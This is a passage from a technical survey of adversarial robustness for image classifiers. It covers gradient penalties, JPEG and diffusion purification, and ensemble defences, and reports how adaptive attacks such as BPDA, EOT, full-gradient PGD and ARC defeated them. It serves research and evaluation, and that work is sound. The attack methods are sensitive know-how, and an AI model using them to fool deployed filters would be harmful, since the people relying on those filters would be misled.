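The plain input-gradient penalty has since done much better on ImageNet. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained a Swin Transformer, a vision transformer that computes attention within small windows of the image, using the L1 penalty from the first-order derivation and no attacked images. This model and the adversarially trained model they compared it with both started from an ordinary pretrained network.

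| Training | Clean accuracy | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | Seconds per batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.19% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.75 |
| Gradient penalty | 77.78% | 72.04% | 66.20% | 51.58% | 1.85 |
| Adversarial training (3-step PGD) | 77.20% | 72.46% | 67.38% | 56.12% | 2.94 |

All robust accuracies are measured under AutoAttack. At the usual perturbation budget, the penalty comes within 4.5 points of adversarial training's robust accuracy with about 63% of the computation. Raising the penalty's weight brought robust accuracy to 52.48% and lowered clean accuracy by about 1.5 points.

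The choice of activation function explains much of the difference from earlier failures. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained three versions of ResNet-50 that differed only in their activation function. With ReLU, the penalty gave 6.82% robust accuracy, and clean accuracy fell to 16.94%. With GeLU, a smooth alternative, it gave 30.00% robust accuracy, close to the 32.64% of adversarial training on the same network. Adversarial training itself gained only about one point from the switch. The penalty is more sensitive because double backpropagation differentiates the gradient, and a ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its gradient is constant within each piece and jumps at the joins. The second derivative is therefore zero or undefined and gives training little useful guidance. Even on smooth networks, the penalty failed without an adaptive optimiser and a very low initial learning rate.

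The gap to adversarial training is 0.4 points at 1/255, 1.2 at 2/255 and 4.5 at 4/255. The gap should widen like this if the loss is curved, because the first-order approximation gets worse with distance. The usual CIFAR-10 budget is 8/255, twice the largest in the table, so the ImageNet result does not imply that the penalty would come as close there. The comparison also slightly favours the penalty at small budgets, because the adversarially trained model was trained for 4/255.

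Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also returned to the idea behind JARN. They penalised the angle between the gradient of a class score and an edge map of the image, instead of training a discriminator. The penalty does not constrain the gradient's size, yet the Swin Transformer reached 35.02% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255. Image-like gradients can therefore bring some real robustness, though far less than making the gradients small.

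## Input preprocessing and purification

A preprocessing defence leaves the classifier unchanged and cleans the image before classification. If $f$ is the classifier and $g$ the cleaning step, the system predicts $f(g(x))$ for an image $x$. The cleaning step should remove the attacker's changes and keep the details the classifier relies on. When $g$ uses a generative model to rebuild the image, researchers call the method purification.

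The approach is attractive because a developer can put the same cleaning step in front of any network, even one too expensive to retrain. Unlike adversarial training, it also doesn't require choosing one kind of attack to defend against beforehand. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022) compared the two approaches on CIFAR-10 in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*. A network adversarially trained against L-infinity changes of 8/255 had 49.0% accuracy against these, 19.2% against L2 changes of length 1, and 4.8% against an attack that shifts pixels slightly instead of recolouring them. An ordinary network behind their purification step scored 70.0%, 70.9% and 55.0%. Results like these explain why so many people have worked on purification, although later attacks greatly reduced the figures.

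### Rounding, blurring, JPEG and resizing

The simplest cleaning steps throw away fine detail, in the hope that the attacker's changes go with it.

- **Bit-depth reduction** stores each colour value with fewer bits. Keeping four of the eight bits leaves 16 possible values, much like the rounding defence in the section on gradient masking.
- **Blurring** replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbourhood, so neighbouring changes with opposite signs cancel.
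- **JPEG compression** splits the image into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels, describes each block as a sum of coarse and fine patterns, and rounds the strength of each pattern, usually the fine ones most heavily.
- **Random resizing and padding** changes the size and position of the image on every run, so that a change tuned to one layout may not fit the next.

None of these defences stops an attacker who includes the cleaning step in the attack. Guo and colleagues argued in 2017 that JPEG compression was a very effective defence. In the same year Shin and Song wrote a differentiable version of JPEG, ran gradient attacks through it and bypassed the defence entirely. The EOT attack described earlier reduced the accuracy of Xie and colleagues' random resizing and padding defence to zero. Das and colleagues did not expect anyone to use *Shield* (2018), their JPEG defence, on its own.

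In *Keep It Real*, Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) measured how much an attack's success depends on what the attacker takes into account. They put several codecs, programs that compress and restore images, in front of an ordinary ResNet-50 and attacked ImageNet photographs with a budget of 4/255. The Hyperprior and CRDR codecs use neural networks.

| Attack | JPEG | Hyperprior | CRDR, realistic setting |
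|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.30% | 78.73% | 61.72% |
| PGD on the classifier alone | 65.68% | 48.76% | 59.80% |
| PGD with the codec's own gradient | 8.72% | 78.84% | 35.88% |
| BPDA with the identity function | 18.70% | 10.94% | 56.36% |
| BPDA with a network trained to imitate the codec | 5.19% | 0.98% | 47.62% |

An attacker who ignores JPEG compression lowers accuracy by less than five points, but one who accounts for it reduces accuracy to almost zero. Hyperprior's apparent robustness is more misleading. PGD using Hyperprior's own gradient has no effect, and the result hardly changed when Räber and colleagues replaced that gradient with random numbers, so the gradient carried no useful information. The imitation network provided a useful gradient, and accuracy fell below 1%. That attack ran for 100 steps while the others ran for ten, which may account for some of its advantage.

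Repeating a weak cleaning step mostly makes the gradient less useful to an attacker. Räber and colleagues passed each image through JPEG compression 50 times and attacked at 8/255. Accuracy was 67.92% when the attack differentiated through all 50 rounds, but 7.10% when it differentiated through only one, even though one round is a less faithful model of the defence.

### Tests that leave the defence out

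Favourable reports about these transformations still appear. *Evaluating the Robustness of Deep Learning Models against Adversarial Attacks* (Luján-Mora, 2024) recommends noise reduction, compression and Gaussian blurring as effective countermeasures. Its abstract mentions no attack designed to defeat them, and reports that FGSM and PGD lowered the accuracy of an undefended network, VGG16, by only about 25% on average. Undefended networks normally lose nearly all their accuracy to PGD, so the attacks were probably weak or the perturbation budgets very small. Recovering accuracy with a blur after such an attack is weak evidence of robustness.

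Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer (2026), in *Evasion Attacks*, a study written for teaching, ran the same kind of test and drew a more careful conclusion. Their small MNIST network was 98.63% accurate on clean digits and 32.47% under 20-step PGD at a budget of 0.15. When they rounded the attacked images, which they had computed without the defence, to 16 grey levels, accuracy rose to 46.56%. Five random starts gave gains between 14.08 and 14.60 points, so the effect is not chance, but they describe it as partial and use it only as an illustration.

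The gain probably arises because rounding shrinks the attack's changes to the image. Sixteen evenly spaced levels lie 1/15 apart, so a black pixel raised by 0.15 rounds down to 0.133, and a white pixel lowered by 0.15 also ends up 0.133 from its original value. Most MNIST pixels are black or white, so rounding reduces the attack's effective budget to about 0.133. The study measured 75.14% accuracy at a budget of 0.10 and 32.47% at 0.15. Linear interpolation gives about 47% at 0.133, almost exactly what the defence achieved. At a budget of 0.17, the same rounding would enlarge the change to 0.2 and help the attacker.

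Rounding has also returned in malware detection. Chaudhary and Doppalpudi (2025), in *Efficient Adversarial Malware Defense via Trust-Based Raw Override and Confidence-Adaptive Bit-Depth Reduction*, round a file's features more coarsely when the classifier is unsure, and report attack success rates of 31–37% at 1.76 times the usual computation. They attribute their strongest result, against an optimisation-based attack, to rounding disrupting gradients. This is gradient masking, which makes the result less convincing. They do run sensible checks, treating rounding as the identity function when computing gradients and using an automatic version of PGD. But their system also uses random dropout and a second set of features, and an adaptive attack would have to handle all three at once.

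### Codecs that invent detail

Of the codecs in the table, CRDR held up best. Its developers trained it for realism as well as accurate reconstruction, so its decoder fills in plausible detail, such as the texture of a leaf, where compression has discarded the original. A setting controls how much detail it invents. Räber and colleagues found that more realism always meant higher accuracy under attack, whereas more compression helped only until the image lost information the classifier needed. They suggest that the invented detail hides the attacker's changes and keeps the restored image close to the photographs the classifier was trained on.

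Their headline tests used ten PGD steps. The strongest of their adaptive attacks left the realistic setting with 34.50% accuracy at 4/255. On 5,000 images they then ran ordinary PGD for longer:

| PGD steps | Realistic setting, 4/255 | Plain setting, 4/255 | Realistic setting, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 36.10% | 16.24% | 24.36% |
| 50 | 23.30% | 9.38% | 10.86% |
| 100 | 20.84% | 8.24% | 8.86% |
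| 400 | 19.22% | 7.68% | 6.46% |

Realism still more than doubles the accuracy, so it has a real effect, but 19.22% is modest. Nie and colleagues list an adversarially trained ResNet-50 with nearly the same clean accuracy (62.56%) that kept 31.06% accuracy under AutoAttack at this budget.

Räber and colleagues conclude that gradient masking does not explain the advantage, partly because the loss surface is no rougher with realism than without it, although both surfaces are about six times as rough as the classifier's alone. Some of their other results suggest some masking. At 8/255, attacking with gradients computed at a lower realism setting reduced accuracy to 21.18%, compared with 24.32% using the defence's own gradients. They acknowledge that standard PGD does not fully overcome the remaining masking. They did not combine the lower realism setting with 400 steps, so the true accuracy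 is probably below 19%.

### Diffusion purification, step by step

Nie and colleagues used a diffusion model for purification and called the method DiffPure. It works as follows:

1. Mix the input $x_a$, which may be an attacked image, with random noise $\eta$:

$$x(t^*) = \sqrt{\alpha(t^*)}\,x_a + \sqrt{1-\alpha(t^*)}\,\eta$$

2. Let the diffusion model estimate the noise in the result, remove a little of it and add a smaller amount of fresh noise. Repeat until no noise remains.
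3. Give the restored image to an ordinary classifier.

The time $t^*$, between 0 and 1, sets how much noise is added, and $\alpha$ falls as $t^*$ grows. For CIFAR-10 with an attack limit of 8/255, Nie and colleagues used $t^* = 0.1$. With the standard noise schedule, $\alpha$ is about 0.90, so the mixture contains the image at 95% of its original strength and noise with a standard deviation of about 41 levels out of 255. This is about five times the 8 levels by which the attacker may change a value.

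Nie and colleagues give two theorems for choosing $t^*$. As noise is added, the distributions of attacked and clean images become steadily more alike, which favours a large $t^*$. But the restored image can also end up further from the clean one as $t^*$ grows, which favours a small $t^*$. As this trade-off suggests, accuracy under attack rose and then fell as they increased the noise. The theorems do not guarantee robustness, because two distributions can move closer together while the remaining difference is still enough to fool the classifier.

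With a WideResNet-28-10 classifier on CIFAR-10, DiffPure had 89.02% clean accuracy and 70.64% robust accuracy, measured with AutoAttack on 512 test images. The best adversarially trained network of that size without extra data had 65.24% robust accuracy. On ImageNet at 4/255, DiffPure's robust accuracy was higher than adversarial training's by 3.0 points with a ResNet-50 and by 7.7 points with a small vision transformer. Nie and colleagues acknowledged that purification is too slow for real-time use and cannot handle changes to an image's colours.

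### Why the gradients are hard to compute

A white-box attack has to differentiate through the whole purification, which runs the diffusion network about 100 times in a row for each image. Backpropagation through that many runs needs more memory than a graphics card usually has. Two other obstacles are that gradients can vanish or explode over such a long chain and that the noise is random. *DiffAttack* (2023) names these three problems as the reason earlier automatic attacks failed on diffusion purification.

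Nie and colleagues avoided the memory problem with the adjoint method, which solves a second equation backwards to reconstruct the path from the noisy image to the restored one and computes the gradient along the way. Memory use stays constant because the path is not stored. In theory the gradient is exact, but a computer solves such equations in finite steps, and the errors can add up until the attack follows a poor direction.

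BPDA with the identity function needs no gradient of the purifier, and several papers had treated it as the strongest attack available. It assumes that the purifier barely changes the image. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) compares purifiers on unaltered images. Blurring and JPEG change them little, so BPDA works well, but diffusion purifiers redraw much of the image, so the approximation is poor and the attack weak. Replacing the identity function with a trained imitation of the purifier also failed for a diffusion purifier. Räber and colleagues used about 2,000 GPU hours on that experiment, and the resulting attack at 8/255 left accuracy no lower than on clean images. They suspect that the imitation could not capture how much the purifier's output varies from run to run.

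### What better gradients found

Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, simplified the gradient computation by attacking a shortened version of the purification. A diffusion model can remove the same amount of noise in a few large steps or many small ones, so they used few enough steps for ordinary backpropagation and tested the resulting images on the full defence. *ADBM* (2024) later computed the gradient through the full process, with checkpointing to save memory. Both used PGD with 200 steps and averaged the gradient over 20 random runs at each step. For a purifier with 100 denoising steps, attacking the full process this way takes 400,000 forward passes through the diffusion network per image, and as many backward passes.

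| Attack on DiffPure, CIFAR-10 at 8/255 | Accuracy | Measured by |
|---|---|---|
| BPDA with averaging | 81.40% | Nie and colleagues |
| PGD with averaging, adjoint gradient | 74.38% | Lee and Kim |
| AutoAttack, adjoint gradient | 70.64% | Nie and colleagues |
| AutoAttack, shortened process | 63.60% | Lee and Kim |
| PGD with averaging, shortened process | 46.84% | Lee and Kim |
| PGD with averaging, full gradient | 45.83% | *ADBM* |

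The last two figures come from different ways of computing the gradient and agree to within a point, so about 46% is a much better estimate for DiffPure than 70.64%. The choice of attack also matters. With the shortened process, AutoAttack left DiffPure 17 points more accurate than PGD did, whereas it usually leaves adversarially trained networks less accurate than PGD does. One such network of the same size had 66.01% under PGD and 63.38% under AutoAttack. The two defences therefore look equal under AutoAttack alone, although their lowest scores are 63.38% and 46.84%. *Adversarial Guided Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2024) finds the same reversal.

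Other purifiers lost more. ADP, an earlier method built on a similar generative model, fell from 66.91% under BPDA to 33.48%. DISCO, which rebuilds images with a different kind of network, fell from 47.18% to 0%.

GDMP adds guidance, which pulls the image towards the input during denoising so that the restored picture keeps its content. Lee and Kim tested it with no guidance and with two ways of measuring similarity to the input. Under BPDA, the three versions had similar accuracy, at 75.23%, 75.59% and 74.02%. With real gradients, accuracy fell to 38.44%, 24.06% and 6.88%. The version with the highest clean accuracy, 93.75%, was the worst under attack. This makes sense, since a purifier that stays closer to its input also keeps more of the attacker's changes.

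Lee and Kim then proposed their own defence, which purifies the image eight times and adds less noise in the early rounds. It scored 55.82% on CIFAR-10, better than DiffPure but about ten points below the best adversarially trained network of that size. On ImageNet at 4/255 it scored 42.15%, three points ahead of adversarial training on the same architecture. Räber and colleagues object that Lee and Kim tested it only with the attack that had beaten DiffPure and did not look for an attack suited to the new defence. In their own small test, a simplified version with nine denoising steps scored about 20% on ImageNet at 8/255. This does not contradict the 42.15%, because the perturbation budget was twice as large.

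### One random run or many

A system whose purifier adds random noise may label the same attacked image correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. For example, an attack might succeed on 30% of runs. The system's robust accuracy therefore depends on how the tester counts such images.

- If the tester classifies each image once, this image contributes 0.7 of a correct answer on average.
- If the attacker can submit the image ten times and needs one success, the attack works with probability $1 - 0.7^{10}$, or 97%.
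- If the defender runs the purifier a hundred times and takes the most common label, the attack almost never works.

Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, attribute the apparent robustness of diffusion purification to inaccurate gradients and to evaluations that test a single random purification. They report that the defence collapses once the evaluation accounts for attackers resubmitting an input. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *DiffHammer*, also criticise single-run evaluations, and they found a flaw in the usual averaging of gradients. If brightening a pixel would fool half of the random runs and darkening it would fool the other half, the gradients average to zero and the attack does nothing. The *DiffHammer* attack instead concentrates on the runs that are easiest to exploit.

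*Stochastic Security* (2020) takes the opposite view, treating the average output over many runs as the real classifier and counting an attack as successful only if it fools that classifier. This is fair if the deployed system also averages, but every prediction then requires many purifications. Lee and Kim found that averaging mostly improved accuracy on clean images, by 8.17 points in one setting with 40 runs, and barely changed robust accuracy. For a system that purifies once and lets people try again, such as an upload filter, counting resubmissions gives the best measure of the risk.

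Räber and colleagues ran a 100-step attack on Lee and Kim's simplified defence, using 64 photographs that it had classified correctly, and checked each one after every step. Accuracy averaged 28.1% over the last 50 steps, but only nine photographs (14.1%) were classified correctly at every step. The stricter count also includes chance errors, because a random purifier sometimes mislabels even an unaltered photograph when it is tested a hundred times. To separate these errors from the attack's effect, the study would have needed the same count for unaltered photographs.

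*DiffBreak* also disputes the premise behind purification, that a diffusion model moves any input back towards natural images. Kassis and colleagues argue that gradient attacks act on the diffusion model itself and steer what it produces. The purifier can then turn an attacked photograph of a cat into an image that the classifier treats as natural but still labels wrongly.

Their most damaging attack makes smooth, low-frequency changes, guided by a measure of how similar two pictures look to a person. *TARO* (2026) ran it on CIFAR-10 against a version of DiffPure and against single-step purification, and both had 0.0% accuracy. The attack has no fixed limit on each colour value, so the result does not replace the 46% at 8/255, but it does count against the claim that purification copes with unforeseen kinds of attack.

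### Does randomness help?

DiffPure's developers gave evidence that randomness was essential. When they replaced the denoising process with a deterministic one, which adds no fresh noise, robust accuracy fell from 70.64% to 39.86%. Much of that gap came from the attack. Using an attack with full gradients, *ADBM* reported 45.83% for a random sampler and 41.21% for a deterministic one. Lee and Kim found a gap of about eight points at the usual noise level and none at twice the noising time. Fresh noise seems to have hindered the weaker attack more than it protected the classifier.

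*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) went further by giving the attacker the purifiers' random draws in advance. The purifiers could then remove little of the attacker's changes, so their robustness had come from using randomness to evade attacks. A real attacker cannot know draws that the system makes afresh for each image, so the experiment shows where the robustness comes from but does not break the defence in practice. The paper proposes training the diffusion model on attacked images so that it also learns to remove the changes.

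In *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, Gao, Shumailov and colleagues found that most random preprocessing defences, including random cropping and rescaling, have too little randomness to withstand even ordinary PGD, which does not average over the random choices. They also describe a trade-off that adding randomness does not remove. A classifier behind a random crop is useful only if it gives the same answer for most crops, but the more alike it treats them, the more likely a change computed for one crop will work for the others.

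This argument is convincing for crops and resizing, where developers want the classifier to ignore the transformation. It fits diffusion purification less neatly, because the purifier redraws part of the picture and the classifier may respond quite differently to each version. The 20-run average did find effective attacks on diffusion purification, but it took an enormous amount of computation. Gao concludes that random defences still make black-box attacks harder, which helps when an attacker has to pay for each query. For white-box robustness, the best case for randomness is randomised smoothing, where the vote over noisy copies comes with a proof. Tramèr and colleagues likewise found that defences without a principled role for randomness rarely benefit from adding it.

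### Purifying in front of a robust network

A cleaning step works with any classifier, so a developer could put one in front of an adversarially trained network to try to combine their benefits. Nie and colleagues reported that this worked, but under Lee and Kim's attack it lowered accuracy. A TRADES network fell from 55.32% to 54.02% with DiffPure-style noise and to 51.52% with more noise, while a stronger network fell from 69.03% to 58.24% and 52.97%, respectively. Räber and colleagues put CRDR in front of the 11 leading ImageNet models on RobustBench, and every one lost accuracy at every budget they tried. The best model under PGD at 4/255 dropped from 70.66% to 66.76%. A robust network probably depends on details that the cleaning step removes or redraws.

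Preprocessing may perform differently when the network trains with the filter. *A Combination of Noise and Bilateral Filters* adds Gaussian noise, then applies a filter that blurs surfaces but keeps edges, and also uses adversarial training. It reports the second-best AutoAttack result on RobustBench with about 35% of the training computation of the leading defences. AutoAttack was too weak a test of DiffPure, which also adds noise, so this defence cannot be ranked until someone tests it using PGD with averaged gradients.

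### What nobody has tested properly

The largest gap is diffusion-based codecs, which produce the most realistic images. Räber and colleagues' argument implies that these should be the hardest to attack, but the team left them out because they required too much computation.

The computing time needed for attacks also limits what researchers know about diffusion purification on large images. The successful attack by Räber and colleagues took two days on two A100 graphics cards to process 64 photographs. At that rate, testing 5,000 ImageNet images would take one card over 300 days. Lee and Kim's CIFAR-10 figures, like Nie's, rest on 512 images, which leaves a sampling error of about four percentage points either way.

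The newest purifiers have had little independent scrutiny. *TARO*, for instance, reports substantial accuracy under the low-frequency attack that reduced DiffPure's accuracy to zero, both when the attack targets TARO directly and when it uses images crafted against DiffPure. Images crafted against a different defence are a weak test, and the team that built TARO ran the direct attack itself.

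## Ensembles of models

An ensemble combines the predictions of several networks into one answer. Developers have long used ensembles to raise accuracy on ordinary inputs, because networks that start from different random parameters make somewhat different mistakes. Ensembles might also defend against attacks, since a change that fools one network may not fool the others, and an attacker would then have to fool several at once.

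Developers combine the members of an ensemble in four main ways:

- Averaging takes the mean of the members' class probabilities, or of their raw scores.
- Voting counts only each member's top label.
- Random choice picks one member for each input, so a prediction costs no more than with a single network.
- A learned mixture gives the members different weights, which may depend on the image.

Averaging the networks' probabilities gives confident networks more influence than a majority vote does. If two networks give a photograph of a cat 60% for cat and 40% for dog, and an attacker has pushed a third to 99% for dog, the average is about 60% for dog. A majority vote would still be correct, because two of the three networks classify the image as a cat.

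### How much a vote could help

Suppose an attacker can fool each of three networks on 30% of images, and these failures are independent. A majority vote fails when at least two members are wrong, which happens with probability

$$3 \times 0.3^2 \times 0.7 + 0.3^3 = 0.216$$

The attacker's success rate therefore falls from 30% to 21.6%. Adding members lowers it further, but only if each member is right more often than it is wrong:

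| Members | Vote fails if each member fails on 30% | Vote fails if each member fails on 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 60% |
| 3 | 21.6% | 64.8% |
| 11 | 7.8% | 75.3% |

PGD fools an ordinary network on nearly every image at the usual budgets, so a vote among ordinary networks has little to work with.

Independence is also a strong assumption. If an attacker can fool each of three networks on 30% of images, the majority vote could fail on no images, if no image fools more than one network, or on as many as 45%, if every vulnerable image fools exactly two.

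### One change against all members

Adversarial images often transfer between networks, but a white-box attacker doesn't have to rely on this. They can treat the whole ensemble as one large network and follow the average of the members' gradients:

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \nabla_x L_k(x, y)$$

A single perturbation can shift the scores of several models at once, even when the models have nothing in common. With a budget of 8/255, an attacker could shift the score of the linear classifier from the first section by 9.6. If two such classifiers have weights with unrelated signs, the signs agree on about half of the colour values, and the same change to any of those values moves both scores in the direction the attacker wants. On the other half, a change that moves one score in that direction moves the other score the opposite way. By changing only the values where the signs agree, the attacker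 shifts both scores by about 4.8.

With an ensemble of ten unrelated classifiers, a single change to the input can still shift each classifier's score by about 2.4, enough to push a 90% probability below 50%. The shift shrinks with the square root of the number of classifiers, so using ten reduces it by a factor of about three, not ten.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, trained ten ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 in the ordinary way and attacked them with the two strongest parts of AutoAttack. The average of the ten was more robust than a single network at every perturbation budget, but its accuracy at 8/255 was still about 0%.

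### Combining weak defences

A developer might instead combine several defences, each only slightly effective. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei et al., 2017) tested three of these combinations against an attacker who knew about them. For up to 100 test images from each dataset, it looked for the smallest change, measured by L2 length, that would fool the system.

Feature squeezing runs the classifier on the original image, a copy with its colours rounded to fewer levels and a smoothed copy, and rejects the image if the three outputs differ too much. Its developers chose these two steps to complement each other, since rounding removes small changes to many pixels and smoothing removes large changes to a few. He et al. still fooled it on every image. On MNIST they needed an average change of 4.76, compared with 3.86 for rounding alone and 1.38 with no defence.

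On CIFAR-10, attacks on the combination needed a smaller change to the image (0.60) than attacks on rounding alone (0.95). But an image that passes the combined check must also fool the rounded copy, or nearly so. This suggests that a better attack on rounding alone was available and that 0.95 overstated what rounding contributes.

Another defence combined a general classifier with up to 20 specialists, each covering only some of the classes. He et al. added up the attack losses of every member that could vote for their target label and fooled all of these members together. The average change to the images was 2.50, about 81% more than for a single MNIST network.

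Their third combination joined three detectors designed separately by other teams, and rejected an image if any of them flagged it. The attacker treated the highest of the three detector scores as the score of an extra class called "adversarial" and avoided that class. The attack needed a change of 0.18 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.11 for an undefended network.

| Images computed against | Fool Gong's detector | Fool Metzen's detector | Fool Feinman's detector |
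|---|---|---|---|
| Gong's detector | 100% | 43% | 96% |
| Metzen's detector | 51% | 100% | 92% |
| Feinman's detector | 21% | 18% | 100% |

Gong's detector uses the image, Metzen's uses the network's inner layers, and Feinman's measures how unusual the last hidden layer's activations are. Yet of the images computed against Metzen's detector alone, 51% also fooled one of the other two and 92% fooled the other, so at least 43% must have fooled all three.

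*ATHENA* (2020) revived the idea on a larger scale. It trains one classifier for each of many image transformations and combines them, for example by majority vote. *Where Does the Robustness Come from?* (2020) designed adaptive attacks on ensembles of this type and concluded that the ensembles do not provide the expected robustness.

### Training the members to differ

If similar members are the problem, training could push them apart. Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*, did not want members to disagree about the correct label, since that would cost accuracy. They made them disagree about the wrong ones. For each member they take the probabilities of all the wrong classes and rescale this list to length 1. If the lists are the columns of a matrix $M$, the diversity is

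$$\det(M^\top M)$$

The diversity of two members equals $1 - \cos^2\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between their lists of wrong-class probabilities. It is 0 if the lists are the same and 1 if they share no wrong class. Training rewards high diversity and some uncertainty in the averaged prediction. In the ideal case, three networks each give a dog photograph 70% for dog and spread the other 30% over three of the nine wrong classes, with no two networks sharing a wrong class. An attack that pushes the first network towards "car" then does little to push the other two the same way.

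For an ensemble of three small networks on CIFAR-10, accuracy under PGD rose from 23.4% to 48.4% at a budget of 0.01, and from 6.6% to 30.4% at 0.02 (about 5 out of 255 pixel levels). Clean accuracy did not fall, and training took only about 10% longer.

The attack was weak, however, because PGD started from a random point and took ten steps of one tenth of the budget. About half of the colour values start on the wrong side of the original value and cannot reach the far edge of the budget in ten steps. The published results hint at this problem, since a version of the attack without the random start did slightly better, reducing accuracy to 46.6% instead of 48.4%. The defence was one of 13 that Tramèr and colleagues broke in 2020.

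Later methods make the members differ in other ways. DVERGE (2020) uses an adversarial training objective to make them rely on different fragile features. TRS (2021) trains them to be smooth and to have different gradients, based on a theoretical result that attacks transfer poorly only if both conditions hold.

Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, tested three published DVERGE networks for CIFAR-10. Each network correctly classified about 87% of the adversarial images computed against the other two, but almost none of those computed against itself. Training had greatly reduced transfer, as intended, so an attack on one network tends to miss the others. But low transfer is little evidence of how well the networks withstand an attack on all of them together.

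Diversity also makes it harder to attack all members of an ensemble jointly. When their gradients are very different, the plain average can point in a direction that has little effect on any of them. Yu, Gao and Xu argued in *MORA* (2022) that the robustness of diverse ensembles is overestimated under standard attacks for this reason, and proposed an attack that keeps adjusting the weight given to each member's gradient.

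### Choosing a member at random

A randomised ensemble picks one member at random for each input, so the attacker cannot know which one will be used. In 2020 Pinot and colleagues proposed a version with two networks, the first trained with ordinary adversarial training and the second only on images that fooled the first. At a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, a pair of ResNet-20 networks trained this way appeared to be 61.10% accurate under attack, compared with 45.66% for the first network alone.

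Pinot and colleagues followed the usual advice for random defences and ran PGD on the expected loss, which they could compute exactly because there were only two networks. Dbouk and Shanbhag proved that this attack can fail even against linear classifiers, where it follows a weighted average of the classifiers' weights and so targets a classifier that may not be in the ensemble. If one change to the input fools the first network and a different change fools the second, either works whenever the system draws the matching network, but their average may fool neither.

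The ARC attack goes through an ensemble's members one at a time. For each member, it adds the change that should fool that member and keeps the result only if the ensemble's average accuracy does not go up. If the members are linear classifiers that all classify the image correctly, ARC always finds an adversarial example when one exists.

| Network, at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 | One adversarially trained network | Random pair, PGD on the expected loss | Random pair, ARC |
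|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 45.66% | 61.10% | 40.71% |
| VGG-16 | 49.02% | 57.82% | 42.93% |
| ResNet-18 | 51.73% | 61.61% | 47.43% |
| WideResNet-28-4 | 51.88% | 63.86% | 48.65% |

Under ARC, every pair is worse than the single network it started from. The system chose the first network about 90% of the time, and 90% of 45.66% is 41.1%, almost exactly what the ResNet-20 pair scored. The second network therefore seems to have contributed nothing under attack. Dbouk and Shanbhag found that the best policy in every case was to use only the first network.

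An earlier result had suggested that the original attack was unsuitable. Restarting it from ten random points should have made it stronger, but accuracy rose slightly, to 62.95%.

The same test reveals a weakness in the DVERGE networks. When one of the three is chosen at random, an attacker who fools only one of them leaves an accuracy of about (0 + 87 + 87)/3, or 58%. PGD on the expected loss reduced accuracy to 43.36% and ARC reduced it to 14.88%, so ARC often found a single change that fooled two or all three networks.

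*On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) derives the conditions under which choosing a member at random can help in principle, and proposes a better way to train the members. Random choice also remains attractive because it needs little computation.

### "Ensemble everything everywhere"

The most ambitious recent ensemble defence came from Fort and Lakshminarayanan. It needs no adversarial training, and combines three ideas.

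The network receives each image at four resolutions at once, from 32 × 32 down to 4 × 4 pixels. Each copy gets random noise, a small random shift and random changes in contrast and colour. The human eye, which constantly makes small movements, inspired this design.

The defence also uses predictions from the inner layers of a single network. Fort and Lakshminarayanan trained a linear classifier on the output of each layer of a ResNet-152. When they altered an image of a dog so that the final layer classified it as a car, the classifiers on most inner layers still labelled it a dog.

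Finally, a rule called CrossMax combines these predictions so that no single one can dominate. It subtracts each predictor's highest score from all of its scores, then subtracts from each class the highest value that any predictor now gives it, and takes the median for each class. For the layers of a single network, which differ in quality, it takes the third-highest value instead. In this invented example, an attacker has fooled the third predictor completely:

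| | Cat | Dog | Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Predictor 2 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Predictor 3, fooled | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Average | 3 | 2 | 7 |
| CrossMax | 0 | −1 | −4 |

CrossMax and averaging can combine the same ensemble's predictions into different answers, such as "cat" from CrossMax and "car" from averaging. Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported robust accuracy of 71.88% on CIFAR-10 and 48.16% on CIFAR-100 at 8/255, under the version of AutoAttack for randomised models. The CIFAR-100 figure was more than five points above the record of 42.67% for adversarially trained models. Light adversarial training raised the two figures to 78.13% and 51.28%. Attacks on the model also produced changes that a person could recognise as the target class, which Fort and Lakshminarayanan took as further evidence of robustness.

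The reported results gave reasons for doubt before anyone else attacked the defence. The CIFAR-10 figures come from 128 test images, so the sampling error is about eight points either way. The results table also lists figures below the headline one for individual attacks in the suite. For the CIFAR-100 model, the second attack left 37.32% accuracy, which is below the record. The headline figure probably counts images as correct if they fooled this randomised model during the attack but not on a fresh run.

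The experiment with the inner layers has the same gap as the DVERGE test, since an attacker who knows the defence will attack all the layers together. CrossMax cannot stop such an attack if every predictor ranks the same wrong class first, because that class scores 0 after both subtractions and no other class can score higher. Recognisable changes are weak evidence of robustness, because JARN's gradients also resembled images and its CIFAR-10 model had 0.26% robust accuracy.

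In November 2024, Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues reported in *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* that the defence's randomness and its way of combining predictions both masked the gradients. They attacked it with standard adaptive techniques, running up to 20 rounds of PGD, each refining the previous round's result. The first version of their paper reported robust accuracy close to zero.

That result was wrong because the attack exceeded its own limit of 8/255 on changes to the image. Each round applied the limit to the change from the previous round's output instead of from the original photograph. Fort (2025) reran the code in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* and found that the largest change was 15.8/255 after two rounds, 23.6/255 after three and 30.5/255 after four. After 20 rounds it could reach 160/255. Fort had noticed the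 problem while trying to reproduce the attack with code that tracked the size of the change. The attackers confirmed the mistake within days and corrected their paper.

| Model and attack, at 8/255 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Full ensemble under AutoAttack, Fort and Lakshminarayanan | 71.88% | 48.16% |
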